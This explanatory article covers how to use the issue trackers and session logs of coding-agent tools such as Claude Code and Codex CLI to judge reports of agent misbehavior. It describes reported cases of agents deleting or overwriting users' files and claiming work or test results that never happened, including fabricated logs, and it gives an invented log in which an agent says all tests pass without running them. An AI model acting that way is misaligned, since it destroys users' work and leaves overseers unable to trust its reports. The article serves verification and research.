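# Issue trackers of coding-agent command-line tools as records of misbehavior

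## What is the issue tracker of a coding agent, and what gets reported there?

A coding-agent command-line interface (CLI) is a program that runs in a terminal and lets a large language model read files, edit them and run commands to carry out a programming task. The user describes the task in ordinary language. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each has a public project page on GitHub, a website where developers keep and discuss code. Users report faults there, and the list of those reports is the tool's issue tracker.

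Most entries are about ordinary software problems, such as a failed login or an error from the company's servers. A smaller number are about the agent's behavior, such as deleting work nobody asked it to delete, ignoring an instruction, or claiming to have finished a job it had not done. Because these reports are public and dated, they are one of the few sources on how coding agents behave on ordinary users' machines. To interpret them properly, a reader needs some idea of which piece of software does what.

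### From a request to an action

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model and a harness. The model generates text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds the prompts, interprets the model's output, runs the tools and manages the session's history. In Anthropic's glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

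Suppose a user types "fix the failing tests". The two components then go through a loop:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, the project's standing instructions, its own built-in directions and a description of the available tools.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which by default runs on the company's servers.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command" or "replace this passage in this file".
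4. The harness interprets the tool call, checks whether the user's settings permit it, and executes it.
5. The harness appends the result to the session's history and sends the history back to the model.
6. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer that contains no further tool call.

For this request, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a plausible sequence of actions: run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Longer tasks can involve dozens of such actions.

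The model does not access the disk directly, so if a file disappears, the harness ran a command that the model requested. The model receives information about the outside world only as text that the harness returns. Its closing message is also generated text, and the loop itself does not force that message to match the record of tool calls.

The harness also determines what text the model sees. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the harness replaces the history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost at this point, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file called CLAUDE.md. Chen and colleagues describe a Codex session (issue 5957) in which the summary left out edits that the agent had already made. The agent then drew up a new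 plan and waited for the user, as if it had just started. So when an agent breaks a rule that the user gave it earlier in a session, the model may have disregarded the rule, or the harness may have stopped supplying it.

The conversation can also contain text the user didn't write. Claude Code adds its own reminders alongside the user's messages, for instance about the attribution line it puts in commits (saved sets of changes to the code). If an agent follows a rule the user doesn't recognize, the rule may have come from the harness.

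Faults also arise when the model's output is valid. Chen and colleagues describe Gemini CLI issue 3037, in which the model wrote a commit message containing backticks. The harness passed the message through the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell treated the text between the backticks as a command and dropped it from the message. To the user, the agent appeared to have mangled the message, but the damage happened after the model wrote it.

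*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) divides the same architecture more finely, into six components: the user interface, prompt construction, the model's reasoning and planning, tool-call handling, command execution, and session-state storage. Only the reasoning component contains the model, and it also includes a good deal of ordinary code for contacting the server and retrying failed requests. Faults can therefore arise in many places outside the model.

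### What the permission mode contributes

The tool checks a model's request before executing it. Anthropic describes this check as a series of steps. Hooks, which are small programs that the user attaches to the tool, run first and can refuse a call. Rules that deny a call or require the agent to ask the user apply regardless of what the hook returned. These rules add to a baseline set by the permission mode, which controls what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the main settings of Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Permissions* describes those of Codex CLI.

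| Tool | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | The harness asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access |
| Claude Code | Accept edits | File edits and common file commands, including `rm` (delete), run without a question inside the working directory |
| Claude Code | Plan | The agent explores and proposes a plan; edits normally wait for the user's approval |
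| Claude Code | Auto | A second model, the classifier, reviews most actions in the user's place and blocks risky ones |
| Claude Code | Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs without a question; explicit deny rules still apply |
| Codex CLI | `:read-only` | Commands can read files but not change them |
| Codex CLI | `:workspace` | Commands can write in the project's folders and in temporary directories |
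| Codex CLI | `:danger-full-access` | Codex lifts its local restrictions on commands |

Claude Code's modes mainly determine whether it asks the user before acting. Codex's profiles set the limits of a sandbox, in which the operating system or the harness restricts what a running command can access. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but as a separate feature. OpenAI labels profiles a beta feature and still supports older sandbox settings, so Codex users may describe their configuration using either set of terms.

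The mode setting matters a great deal when judging a report of misbehavior. In "accept edits" mode, the harness deletes files inside the project folder without prompting the user. A user who loses a file that way can fairly complain that the agent went beyond the task, but not that it bypassed a permission check. The default mode has changed between releases. Older versions of Claude Code started in Manual mode unless the user chose otherwise; from version 2.1.283, terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic cautions that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Two users who never opened the settings can therefore have worked under quite different supervision if they had different releases installed.

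### What an issue is

A GitHub repository is a project's folder of files and the history of every change to them. An issue is a numbered, dated post attached to a repository. Anyone with a free GitHub account can normally open one on a public repository, and nobody has to verify it before it appears. The poster may be a professional developer with a precise diagnosis or a newcomer who has misread a setting. Many projects have an issue form with set questions, including which version the poster was running.

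After a user posts an issue, other users and the project's maintainers can comment on it to confirm the fault, ask for details or offer a workaround. Maintainers, or bots acting for them, add labels such as "bug" and eventually close the issue. Closing an issue removes it from the list of open work but does not necessarily mean that anyone has fixed the fault. Labeling practice differs between repositories, so Zhang and colleagues used the bug label only as a first filter. They then removed by hand, among other things, entries that turned out to be user mistakes or faulty configurations.

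When several people report the same fault, maintainers usually pick one issue as the main one and mark the others as duplicates of it. Gemini CLI issue 13292 is the main issue for a crash that many users ran into. Duplicates make a fault look more frequent in a raw count, but they are also a sign that more than one person had it.

An issue may also link to a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files that maintainers can accept ("merge") or decline. Both users and employees can submit one. A merged pull request that addresses an issue is good public evidence that the maintainers changed the harness in response. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so fewer than 13,491 issues had been filed when Codex issue 13491 was opened. Chen and colleagues collected 8,523 Codex issues in all up to April 2026.

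The tracker does not include every fault that users encounter. In the introduction to its *Claude Code* repository, Anthropic invites users to report faults through a `/bug` command inside the program or by filing a GitHub issue. Reports sent through the command need not be public, and other users give up or complain elsewhere.

### Open code and open trackers

A coding agent can have a public issue tracker even if its source code is not public. OpenAI does publish the code of Codex CLI, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits anyone to read, modify and redistribute it. Google released Gemini CLI under the same licence and, in its announcement, invited developers to inspect the code and report bugs.

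Claude Code, by contrast, is proprietary. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page carried the notice "All rights reserved" and made use of the program subject to the company's terms of service. Agent Safehouse's *Claude Code*, an analysis of the tool's sandboxing, lists documentation, examples, plugins, release notes and scripts for managing issues in the public repository, but not the agent's source code. *Is Claude Code Open Source?*, an article on the site of the software vendor Fast.io, reports that Anthropic accidentally shipped a file with version 2.1.88 on March 31, 2026 that exposed about 512,000 lines of the source. Even if that account is right, the leak gave nobody a licence to use the code, and it covers only one release of a program that changes often.

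This difference limits what an outsider can establish. In Codex issue 4337, a command ran past its time limit, and the agent then stayed in its "working" state indefinitely. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the harness, which killed the main process but left a child process alive and kept waiting for output that never ended. Anyone can check that explanation against Codex's process-management code. If Claude Code showed the same symptom, an outsider could describe it, reproduce it and guess at the cause, but could not lawfully read the harness to confirm the guess. A fix to Claude Code's harness also leaves no public code change to examine, only, at best, a line in the release notes. Outsiders cannot inspect the company's default model in any of the three tools, so open code can answer questions about the harness but not about the model.

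Claude Code is closed-source but has a public and very busy issue tracker, and researchers have handled this combination in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues, writing in July 2026, left Claude Code out and named it as an example of agents that "are closed-source or lack public trackers of issues and PRs" (pull requests). Zhang and colleagues had already counted 14,804 issues in its tracker for their March 2026 study, from which they selected 2,343 closed bug reports for analysis. They call all three repositories "open-source", which is wrong for Claude Code. Their work shows that researchers can classify symptoms from a tracker alone. Causes are harder to determine this way, and the ones they give for Claude Code rest on what users and staff wrote in the threads.

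### What counts as misbehavior

Misbehavior here means that an agent acted outside what the user asked or allowed, or misreported what it did. The term does not imply intent. It covers both cases where the model produced a bad command and cases where the harness failed to pass on the relevant instruction, because a reporter can rarely tell the two apart. Three kinds of report fit this definition.

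- Deletions: the agent destroys files or data that the user wanted to keep, for example when it runs a destructive operation on a repository without proper confirmation, a case that Zhang and colleagues mention.
- Ignored instructions: the agent acts against a direction it has received. In Codex issue 13491, a helper agent was to treat the next message as its own task, but it carried on as if it were the coordinator and tried to launch further helpers.
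- False claims of success: the agent describes work that did not happen. In Codex issue 6562 it reported that it had started the application and inspected network traffic in the browser's developer tools, although the user had never granted access to those tools and the harness had no record of the calls.

The categories overlap. In Codex issue 5807, the agent overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. Chen and colleagues classify this as a failure to follow instructions, but the user also lost data.

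Crashes, login failures and display faults are a different sort of problem. They can take up hours of a user's time, but users generally notice them because an error message appears, the session stops or the screen is garbled. Much misbehavior gives no such signal. Chen and colleagues use the term silent error for a failure in which the agent seems to work normally and no warning appears, so the user has to compare the agent's account with the files or the log to notice anything wrong. Zhang and colleagues keep a separate category for status messages that do not match the actual outcome. These are borderline cases, because the wrong message may come from the interface rather than from the model.

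Most reports in the tracker describe ordinary faults. Zhang and colleagues classified 3,864 closed bug reports from the three tools by symptom. Slightly more than half involved failed communication with servers (18.3%), terminal and display problems (14.0%), commands that hung or failed (12.7%), or login and access problems (6.7%). Changes beyond what the user had requested accounted for 38 reports, and claims of actions that had not taken place for 45. These counts are low partly because Zhang and colleagues attribute a model's occasional wrong output or misread instruction to the model's instability, and treat it as a possible fault of the tool only when it recurs consistently.

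## What does an issue form ask, and what can each answer be checked against?

An issue form is a text file in a project's repository that GitHub displays as a page of labelled boxes. The maintainers write the questions and mark some as required. GitHub rejects a report that leaves a required box empty, but it does not check what the reporter typed there, so "latest" is accepted as a version number.

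OpenAI's *CLI Bug* form for Codex CLI had nine boxes in April 2026, and reporters had to fill in four. The last three rows of the table cover information that is relevant to misbehavior but has no box of its own.

| Information | Required? | Source of the value | What an outsider can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of Codex CLI | Yes | The tool prints it (`codex --version`) | Release notes and the source code at that release |
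| Subscription | Yes | The reporter types it | Nothing public |
| Model | No | The reporter types it | The model's release date |
| Platform | No | The operating system prints it (`uname -mprs`, or a longer command on Windows) | How commands and file names work on that system |
| Terminal program and its version | No | The reporter types it | Reports from other users of the same terminal |
| The problem, with error messages and prompts | Yes | The reporter types or pastes it | For error messages, the source code at that release |
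| Steps to reproduce | Yes | The reporter types them | A fresh run of the same steps |
| Expected behavior | No | The reporter types it | The tool's documentation, or the instruction the user gave |
| Additional information | No | The reporter types it | Depends on the content |
| Permission mode | No box | The reporter, if they think of it | The documentation for that version |
| Logs | No box | The tool, if the reporter attaches them | The rest of the report |
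| Session ("thread") identifier | Requested with the steps, "if applicable" | The tool generates it | The date encoded in it; only OpenAI can open an uploaded session |

This selection suits reports of ordinary faults such as crashes better than reports of misbehavior. To judge a complaint that the agent ignored an instruction, a reader needs the instruction itself. OpenAI asks for prompts in the description of the problem, but reporters can paraphrase them. The fields for expected behavior and the model are optional, although a complaint about an agent's conduct is often a complaint about the model.

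The lack of a question about the permission mode is a bigger problem, because readers can't safely assume the default setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass permissions mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line tool had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a permission prompt. Codex users may behave differently, but these figures suggest that a careful report would need to list the user's own rules as well as the mode.

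If a Claude Code user does name the mode, the version helps to interpret it. Anthropic renamed the "default" mode "Manual" but still accepts the old name in settings, so both names can refer to the same mode. In version 2.1.302 or later, a non-interactive run started with `claude -p` begins in Manual mode unless the user has set another. According to Anthropic, the harness then denies any call that needs approval unless something, such as an allow rule or a hook, approves it. If a user of one of these versions reports that such a run made a change without approval, the most likely explanation is that a rule or hook allowed it and the user forgot to mention it.

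### Values the software prints and values the reporter types

Pasted program output is usually more reliable than a typed answer, because the reporter didn't have to remember or interpret anything. The forum post *Claude Opus 4 loops endlessly & ignores code‑fix instructions*, about the code editor Cursor and its built-in agent, contains both. The user VerysignVL typed "MacOS" as the operating system and pasted a block that Cursor had generated. The block lists the editor's version (1.2.4), the build date (July 10, 2025), the exact commit and the operating system ("Darwin arm64 24.5.0"). Darwin is the core of macOS, so the block confirms the typed answer and adds the processor type.

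It does not mention the model. The title's claim that Claude Opus 4 was responsible comes only from the user.

Program output can mislead too. The command `codex --version` prints the release installed when the user runs it, which may not be the one that was running when the fault occurred. OpenAI's form makes this mistake more likely because it opens with an instruction to make sure the latest version is installed. A user who follows it may update, run the command, and report a release that wasn't used in the session. If the reporter gives the date of the failure, comparing it with the release date catches some of these errors.

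### What a version number can settle

For Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, an outsider can use the version number to find the source code for that release and search it for any error message the reporter quotes. Google publishes Gemini CLI as stable releases, previews, and nightly builds with the newest changes, according to its *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026). A nightly build can be easier to trace than a stable one. For example, the version string `0.1.15-nightly.250803.820169ba` appears to contain the date August 3, 2025 and the start of a commit's identifier. Two nightly builds can share the number 0.1.15 but behave differently, so a reporter who gives only that number leaves out the information needed to tell them apart.

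For Claude Code, outsiders can check a complaint only against the documentation and release notes, but these can still rule out some explanations. Anthropic describes a bug, fixed on April 10, 2026 in version 2.1.101, that occurred only in sessions that had gone unused for some time. A similar complaint from a later version needs a different explanation, unless the fix was incomplete. A complaint from an earlier version might be linked to the bug, but only if the reporter mentions that the session had been idle, which few people would think to do. Anthropic itself needed more than a week to discover and confirm the cause.

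Release notes also record new safeguards. In one release of Claude Code, Anthropic blocked `terraform destroy`, a command that tears down cloud infrastructure, unless the user had asked to destroy those specific resources. Earlier releases did not have this block, so a report of unrequested destruction may be accurate for the release it names but weak evidence about the current one.

However, the company chooses what to include in its release notes, so a behavior's absence from them is weak evidence that nothing changed, particularly for a closed-source program.

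### Why the model field is weaker

The simplest way to check a model name is to compare the report's date with the model's release date. Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Code on November 9, 2026, so a report from October that names this model must be wrong about the model or the date.

Many users give a less exact name, such as "Fable". This is an alias, and the company can change which model it points to. On that same day, Fable 5.2 became the default Fable model, so "Fable" can refer to different models in reports from November 8 and November 10, even if neither reporter changed any setting. Claude Code now also warns users when it automatically updates a requested model to a newer one. Even a user who copies the model's name from a settings file may therefore name a different model from the one that ran.

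Even an exact model name may not explain why a model misbehaved. In April 2026 bcherny, who works on Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News to a user who had supplied identifiers for five sessions. After reading the transcripts and checking the usage data, he wrote that the user's requests had all asked for high effort, but that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages. He wrote that its answers were correct on turns with deep reasoning. If he is right, the behavior varied within a session while the model name and effort setting stayed the same. Nobody outside the company could confirm this from the issue form, because its answers would have been the same for the good and bad turns.

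The servers are another possible source of variation. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI's account of its investigation into problems with Codex, describes plans to test different hardware combinations and audit recent optimizations. Users can't see which machine handled a request. When several people report that a model "got worse" on the same day, they may all have filled in the model field correctly and still be unable to show what changed.

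### What the platform can settle

Knowing the platform is useful because the same command can do different things on different systems. For instance, the explanation for the mangled commit message in Gemini CLI issue 3037 depends on how the usual shells on macOS and Linux treat backticks. Backticks have another meaning in PowerShell, the standard shell on current versions of Windows, so the same symptom there might have a different cause.

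The answer "Windows" is too vague for this test, because many Windows developers run their tools inside WSL, a Linux environment within Windows where the Linux rules apply. OpenAI's form gives "WSL / PowerShell" as an example of a helpful answer to its question about the terminal, but that question is optional.

The following example is invented. A user reports that Claude Code 2.1.150, running on a Mac, destroyed the contents of `Report.txt`. The user had asked the agent to save a summary as `report.txt`. A server error had appeared shortly before, and the user suspects that the harness carried out part of a half-finished reply.

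The version, 2.1.150, is evidence against that suspicion. When a server error cuts off a reply, current versions of Claude Code keep what the model had completed and run any finished tool calls. According to Anthropic, versions before 2.1.199 discarded the partial output and reported the whole turn as an error, so 2.1.150 should not have acted on an interrupted reply.

The platform allows another explanation. By default, macOS treats file names that differ only in capitalization as the same file, so saving `report.txt` would overwrite `Report.txt`. A typical Linux system would keep both files, which would rule out this explanation.

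These two answers narrow the possibilities but don't prove that the overwrite happened. The model might have requested a deletion outright, and checking this would require the record of tool calls.

### Steps to reproduce and session identifiers

For an ordinary program, the best way to test a report is to have another person follow the steps to reproduce and see whether the same fault occurs. This test is less reliable for coding agents because the model can respond differently to the same request. Chen and colleagues add that a failure may depend on a long conversation, the state of the user's files and the model's version. They recommend that developers tell users how to record and share this context.

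A successful reproduction is still strong evidence that the report is accurate, but a failed one is only weak evidence against it, especially if the reporter's steps are a single prompt and the original session ran for hours. The most useful steps include the project's starting commit, the full prompt and the number of attempts, since "two times in twenty" is much more informative than "sometimes".

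Some reporters supply an identifier instead of steps. Users of the Codex app, a desktop version of the tool, can send a session to OpenAI with their feedback and receive an identifier. A link in OpenAI's *Troubleshooting* guide then opens a bug form in which the box for steps already contains "Uploaded thread:" and an identifier. OpenAI's engineers can read the session, but an outsider may have nothing to rerun. OpenAI acknowledges this difference when it instructs agents that read Codex bug reports to use the identifier to look up logs if they have access to them.

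The example identifier in OpenAI's link has the format of a version 7 UUID, a standard type whose first twelve digits encode its creation time, in this case January 30, 2026. An outsider can compare such a date with the reporter's account and with the release dates of the version and model named in the form. A match is only mild support, because anyone can copy an identifier from another report. OpenAI introduced the `/feedback` command in Codex CLI 0.50, so a report of using it in an earlier version must contain an error.

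### Forms that changed

A blank can also result from changes to the form. *Updated bug and feature templates* (Traut, 2026) changed the general Codex bug form on February 2, 2026, because its instructions for finding the version applied only to the command-line tool. Before then, someone reporting a fault in another Codex program, such as an editor extension, may have followed those instructions and given the command-line tool's version instead. By April, the command-line tool had its own form.

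If the share of reports that name a model goes up, users may have become more careful, or OpenAI may have added or reworded a question on the issue form. Researchers who compare reports over time therefore need the form that was in use on the date of each report. They can usually recover it for open repositories, because the form is a file and Git keeps its earlier versions.

### What research says about good bug reports

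For the 2008 paper *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Bettenburg, Just and colleagues surveyed experienced developers and reporters from three large open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. They asked developers which kinds of information they had used and which three had helped most. Among users of steps to reproduce, 83% put them in their top three. The equivalent figure was 57% for stack traces, which list the functions that were running when a program failed, 12% for the version and 4% for the operating system.

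Reporters largely knew what developers wanted, and their ranking of useful information correlated strongly with the developers' own (0.84). But the information they supplied had almost no correlation with the developers' ranking (-0.04). Bettenburg and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the difficulty of producing test cases and steps to reproduce a bug, compared with copying a version number.

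Version and platform matter for judging an agent's conduct, despite their low score. The developers who scored them wanted to repair a program, and they had its code and could run it again. Someone who wants to know whether an agent really exceeded its instructions on a stranger's computer often can't repeat the event, so the version and platform are among the few details they can still check. Errors in these details also cause trouble. Bettenburg and colleagues mention 205 Eclipse reports that users had filed under Windows and that Eclipse later reassigned to Linux.

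Coding agents now also read bug reports. *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (Khatib, Mathews and colleagues, 2026) examined 433 real issues that 87 repair agents had tried to fix. It shares an author, Thomas Zimmermann, with the 2008 study. Agents succeeded more often when the report contained a suggested fix, a script that reproduced the fault, source code from the project or a pointer to the faulty code. They succeeded less often when the report was longer. These are correlations, and long reports may describe harder bugs.

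Khatib and colleagues altered reports while keeping the underlying task the same. The two models they tested depended on pointers to the faulty code and on a description of the expected behavior. Removing section headings or flattening lists could lower the models' success even when all the content remained. This gives maintainers a reason to keep a form's structure, whether a person or a model reads the answers.

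In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for suggested fixes. Among 441 bug reports, those that suggested a fix in code had about four times the odds of a successful repair, and those that suggested one in plain language had about three times the odds. Details of the user's environment had no significant effect. The two studies disagree about the value of describing expected behavior. When Bruno and colleagues removed it along with the steps to reproduce, success did not fall significantly as long as other clues remained. However, the studies used different models and test problems, and Bruno and colleagues' experiment covered only 65 reports, so the two results may not really conflict.

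Both studies started from real faults with known repairs, so neither tested whether a report was true. A suggested fix helps an agent by narrowing the search, but in a report of misbehavior the reporter's diagnosis also needs checking. A form designed mainly for repair agents would ask for more detail about the diagnosis and less about the version, the permission mode and the sequence of events.

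Agents also write bug reports, so a neatly completed form is less informative than it used to be. The maintainers of Electron, a framework for desktop applications, added instructions for AI agents to their bug form because agents' reports were too long, left out sections and concentrated on the wrong information. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Language models classified the reports, and human reviewers examined cases where the models disagreed. The share of reports with AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Across the 101 projects, however, these reports tended to be more complete than others, though maintainers were not necessarily more likely to confirm them.

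Reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the fault had about twice the odds of being valid, while AI help with the writing made no measurable difference. Even so, maintainers rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated reproducers (scripts or steps meant to trigger the fault), compared with 5.14% of the others. Liu and colleagues chose almost all of their projects from those with at most 4,000 issues in the period, which excludes Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The share of AI-written reports could well be higher in those three trackers, because everyone who files a report there has a tool that can write it.

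## What can an attached log prove?

A session log is usually the best evidence in a report of misbehavior, because it lists the commands the agent requested and their results. All three tools save one on the user's disk by default, so many reporters have better evidence than they post. However, the reporter controls the file, so a reader can't be sure the attached copy is complete.

### What the tools store

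Anthropic's *claude directory* describes Claude Code's logs, and Google's *Session management* describes those of Gemini CLI. OpenAI says where Codex CLI stores its logs, and Vaughan's *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (2026) lists what they contain.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | `~/.claude/projects/` | `~/.codex/sessions/` | `~/.gemini/tmp/<project_hash>/chats/` |
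| Format | JSON, one record per line | JSON, one record per line | JSON, one file per session |
| Contents | Messages, tool calls and everything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output | Prompts, responses, tool calls and approval decisions | Prompts, responses, tool inputs and outputs, token counts, and summaries of the model's reasoning where available |
| Default lifetime | 30 days | No age limit in OpenAI's configuration guide | 30 days |

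JSON is a text format that gives each value a name, such as `"version": "2.1.150"`. According to *Gemini CLI Session Files Structure* (lin-guanguo, 2025), Gemini CLI also keeps the user's inputs for the whole project in a separate file, `logs.json`.

Logs record some details more reliably than the issue form does. Every line of a Claude Code log includes the time, the working directory, the Git branch and the tool's version, according to *Claude Code Transcript Format*, a third-party description. The log therefore shows which version was running at the time, even if the reporter entered a different one on the issue form.

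Codex puts similar details in the first line of the file. *Where does claude store conversation history and session data on disk?*, a set of personal notes, reproduces that line from a real session, with version 0.87.0 and a start time of 04:39:22 UTC on January 17, 2026. The file's name gives the time as 23:39:22 on January 16. In *Codex CLI Rollout Files*, Vaughan (2026) describes the time in the name as UTC, but here it was evidently local time, five hours behind. A reader who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the log and the reporter's account conflict.

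The session's identifier, on the same line, encodes the time 04:39:22.152 UTC, which matches the recorded start to the millisecond. Anyone who changed the date in such a log would also have to change the identifier, both inside the file and in its name.

A missing log doesn't by itself make a report suspicious. Claude Code may have deleted the file by the time a maintainer asks for it. Users can also prevent logs from being written, with an environment variable in Claude Code or the `--ephemeral` option in Codex. Gemini CLI has saved sessions by default only since version 0.20.0, according to Google's *Pick up exactly where you left off with Session Management*, so users of earlier releases may have nothing to attach.

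### How a log reaches an issue

Some reporters paste part of the terminal's contents into the issue. Gemini CLI issue 4586, about lost files, contains a transcript. Others attach the log file or a more readable version of it. The software developer Willison (2025) published a Claude Code log along with a version converted to formatted text. Converted logs are much easier to read, but they may leave out the identifiers that connect a tool call to its result, so the original file is more useful for checking.

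A Codex user can instead type `/feedback` to send logs to the maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. The public issue may then contain only an identifier.

Codex users can also paste the output of `/status`, which lists the active model, the approval policy and the folders Codex may write to. This makes up for the missing question about permissions. But the output shows the settings when the user runs the command, and the user may have changed them since the failure.

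### Which evidence is stronger

The table ranks five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, by how well they show what the agent did.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's narration | What the agent told the user | Whether any of it happened |
| A screenshot | What the interface displayed at one moment, such as a permission question | What came before and after |
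| Pasted terminal output | Error messages and results, in searchable form | Which command produced them, if the reporter left it out |
| The structured record of tool calls and results | What the agent requested, in what order, and what came back | Whether the record is complete and unaltered |
| Independent traces, such as Git history, file timestamps and shell history | What state the files were in, without relying on the harness | Who or what made a change |

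The order depends partly on the complaint. If a user reports that the agent falsely claimed success, the narration is essential because it contains the claim.

Narration also appears where a reader might expect a record. *Working With Claude Code Transcripts* reports that Claude, when asked to keep a transcript of its sessions with the user, sometimes forgot and sometimes produced "transcripts" containing summaries. The real record was on disk the whole time, but Claude had not mentioned it despite repeated questions. A reporter who pastes an agent's write-up of an incident has therefore supplied narration, even if it looks like a log. The reasoning summaries in Gemini CLI's files are also text from the model, so they are weak evidence of why it did something.

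Screenshots and pasted text are less reliable when they show only the agent's own message. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, examined 547 safety failures reported in the issue trackers of coding tools. They use "deception" for an unsupported claim that the agent did something and "fabrication" when the agent also produced false evidence, such as an invented terminal log. Neither label implies intent. They found 53 cases of fabrication. An invented test log can look the same as a real one in a screenshot. In the structured record, real output appears as the result of a tool call, while invented output appears only in a message.

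The structured record can also help distinguish the model's errors from the harness's. In the Gemini CLI case with the mangled commit message, the recorded tool input should still contain the words missing from the commit, which would show that the model did not omit them.

An attached log is less reliable as a record of what the model could see. Compaction can discard details, as OpenAI's *Codex Manual* acknowledges, so a log may contain an instruction that the model could no longer see. When someone reports that the agent ignored an instruction, the reader needs to check whether compaction happened between the instruction and the violation.

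Some Codex users have a second record, because the tool can send events to a monitoring server that the user or their employer chooses. This feature is off by default. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists an event that records whether a tool call was approved or denied, and whether the decision came from the user or the configuration. If a user complains that Codex ran a command without asking, this event could show that one of their own rules had approved it.

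Independent traces are valuable because they don't depend on the harness's logging. Git history shows the exact contents of committed files, and on most systems deleting a file updates the modification time of its folder. Shell history normally contains the commands a person typed at the terminal but not those an agent ran, so it is mainly useful for checking whether the user deleted a missing file.

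Git has no copy of a file that the user never added to it, and a user can set a commit's date to anything. These traces are also on the reporter's machine, so they are independent of the agent but not of the reporter. A test run on a public build server is better evidence, since outsiders can read its results.

### Matching a claim to a log

The following log is invented and simplified. A user asks an agent to fix a bug in `dates.py` and tells it not to change the tests. The project has 12 tests, which a program called pytest runs. The agent's closing message is "Fixed the date bug. All tests pass."

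| Time | Call | Request | Exit code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | A | Run `pytest` | 1 | 1 failed, 11 passed |
| 14:03:02 | B | Edit `dates.py`, line 40 | None | File updated |
| 14:03:15 | C | Run `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | 0 | 3 passed |
| 14:04:31 | D | Edit `dates.py`, line 52 | None | File updated |

An exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, and 0 conventionally means success. To check the claim, a reader looks for a test run that could support it. Call A ran all 12 tests before the fix, and one failed. Call C succeeded but covered only 3 tests. The agent then edited `dates.py` again in call D and ran no tests afterwards. So the log contains no run in which all 12 tests passed, and no test of the final version of the file.

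The claim could still be true. An outsider who has the starting commit and the text of both edits can rebuild the final file and run the tests. If all 12 pass, the claim was correct, though the agent hadn't checked it. If any fail, the claim was probably false, unless the outsider's setup differs from the user's.

A reader needs the output as well as the exit code. Suppose call C had been `pytest | tail -n 1`, which sends the output of `pytest` through a second program, `tail`, to keep only the last line. The shell would normally return the exit code of `tail`, which would be 0 even if tests had failed.

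The last step is to compare the log with the files. `git diff` lists changes that the user hasn't committed. Suppose it shows both edits to `dates.py` and a change to `tests/test_dates.py`, which the user had told the agent to leave alone. No call in the log edits that file. The user or another program may have changed it, or the reporter may have left a call out of the log. OpenAI notes that the review panel in the Codex app also includes changes that Codex didn't make.

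Chen and colleagues suggest automating this kind of comparison with tests that check an agent's claims against its session record. Codex issue 6562 would be an easy case because no recorded calls support the agent's claims.

### Trimmed and edited logs

The logs are text files, so a reporter can edit any line. In Claude Code's format, each record contains its own identifier and that of the record before it, and each tool result contains the identifier of its call. If someone deletes a record from the middle, a later record will point to one that no longer exists. Cutting off the end of a log leaves no broken link, and a short script could repair the links after any other edit. Consistent identifiers are therefore only mild evidence that a log is genuine.

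A broken link doesn't prove dishonesty either, because the reporter may have removed a record that contained private code.

Careless trimming is probably a more common problem than forgery. People tend to copy the part of the terminal that alarmed them, often the output without the command above it. Suppose an attached log contains only the line "removed 'build/cache.db'". A reader can't tell whether the agent requested the deletion, a build script did it as a side effect, or the user typed the command.

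A complete log file can also lack the important call. Codex can start helper agents, each with its own thread, and Vaughan writes that each log file covers one thread. If a helper deleted the data, the main conversation's log may not contain the command, and the reporter may not know a second file exists.

### Uploads that only the vendor can read

An upload avoids some of these problems for the vendor. The tool collects the data itself, so the reporter has less chance to trim it, and the vendor may be able to compare it with records on its own servers. Outsiders can still see only the identifier and its date.

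If an employee reads the uploaded log and posts a conclusion, outsiders have to take it on trust. The employee has better access than anyone else in the discussion but works for the company whose product is being criticized, which makes a conclusion against the company more convincing. If the employee blames the user's settings, readers would need to see the relevant lines of the log to check.

Even the logs that the vendor receives can be incomplete. *Log ChatGPT user ID for feedback tags* (Traut, 2026), a change to Codex's code from March 2026, explains that maintainers sometimes had to ask users for their account identifier after they had uploaded their logs. Another change by Traut, *Add timestamps to feedback log lines*, fixed uploads that were much harder to inspect because their lines had no times. The fault appeared mostly in reports from Windows, so maintainers had weaker evidence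 about failures on that system for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct.

A user can upload the session and also post the relevant tool calls in the issue. This gives the vendor the full record and gives other readers something to check.

### What redaction removes

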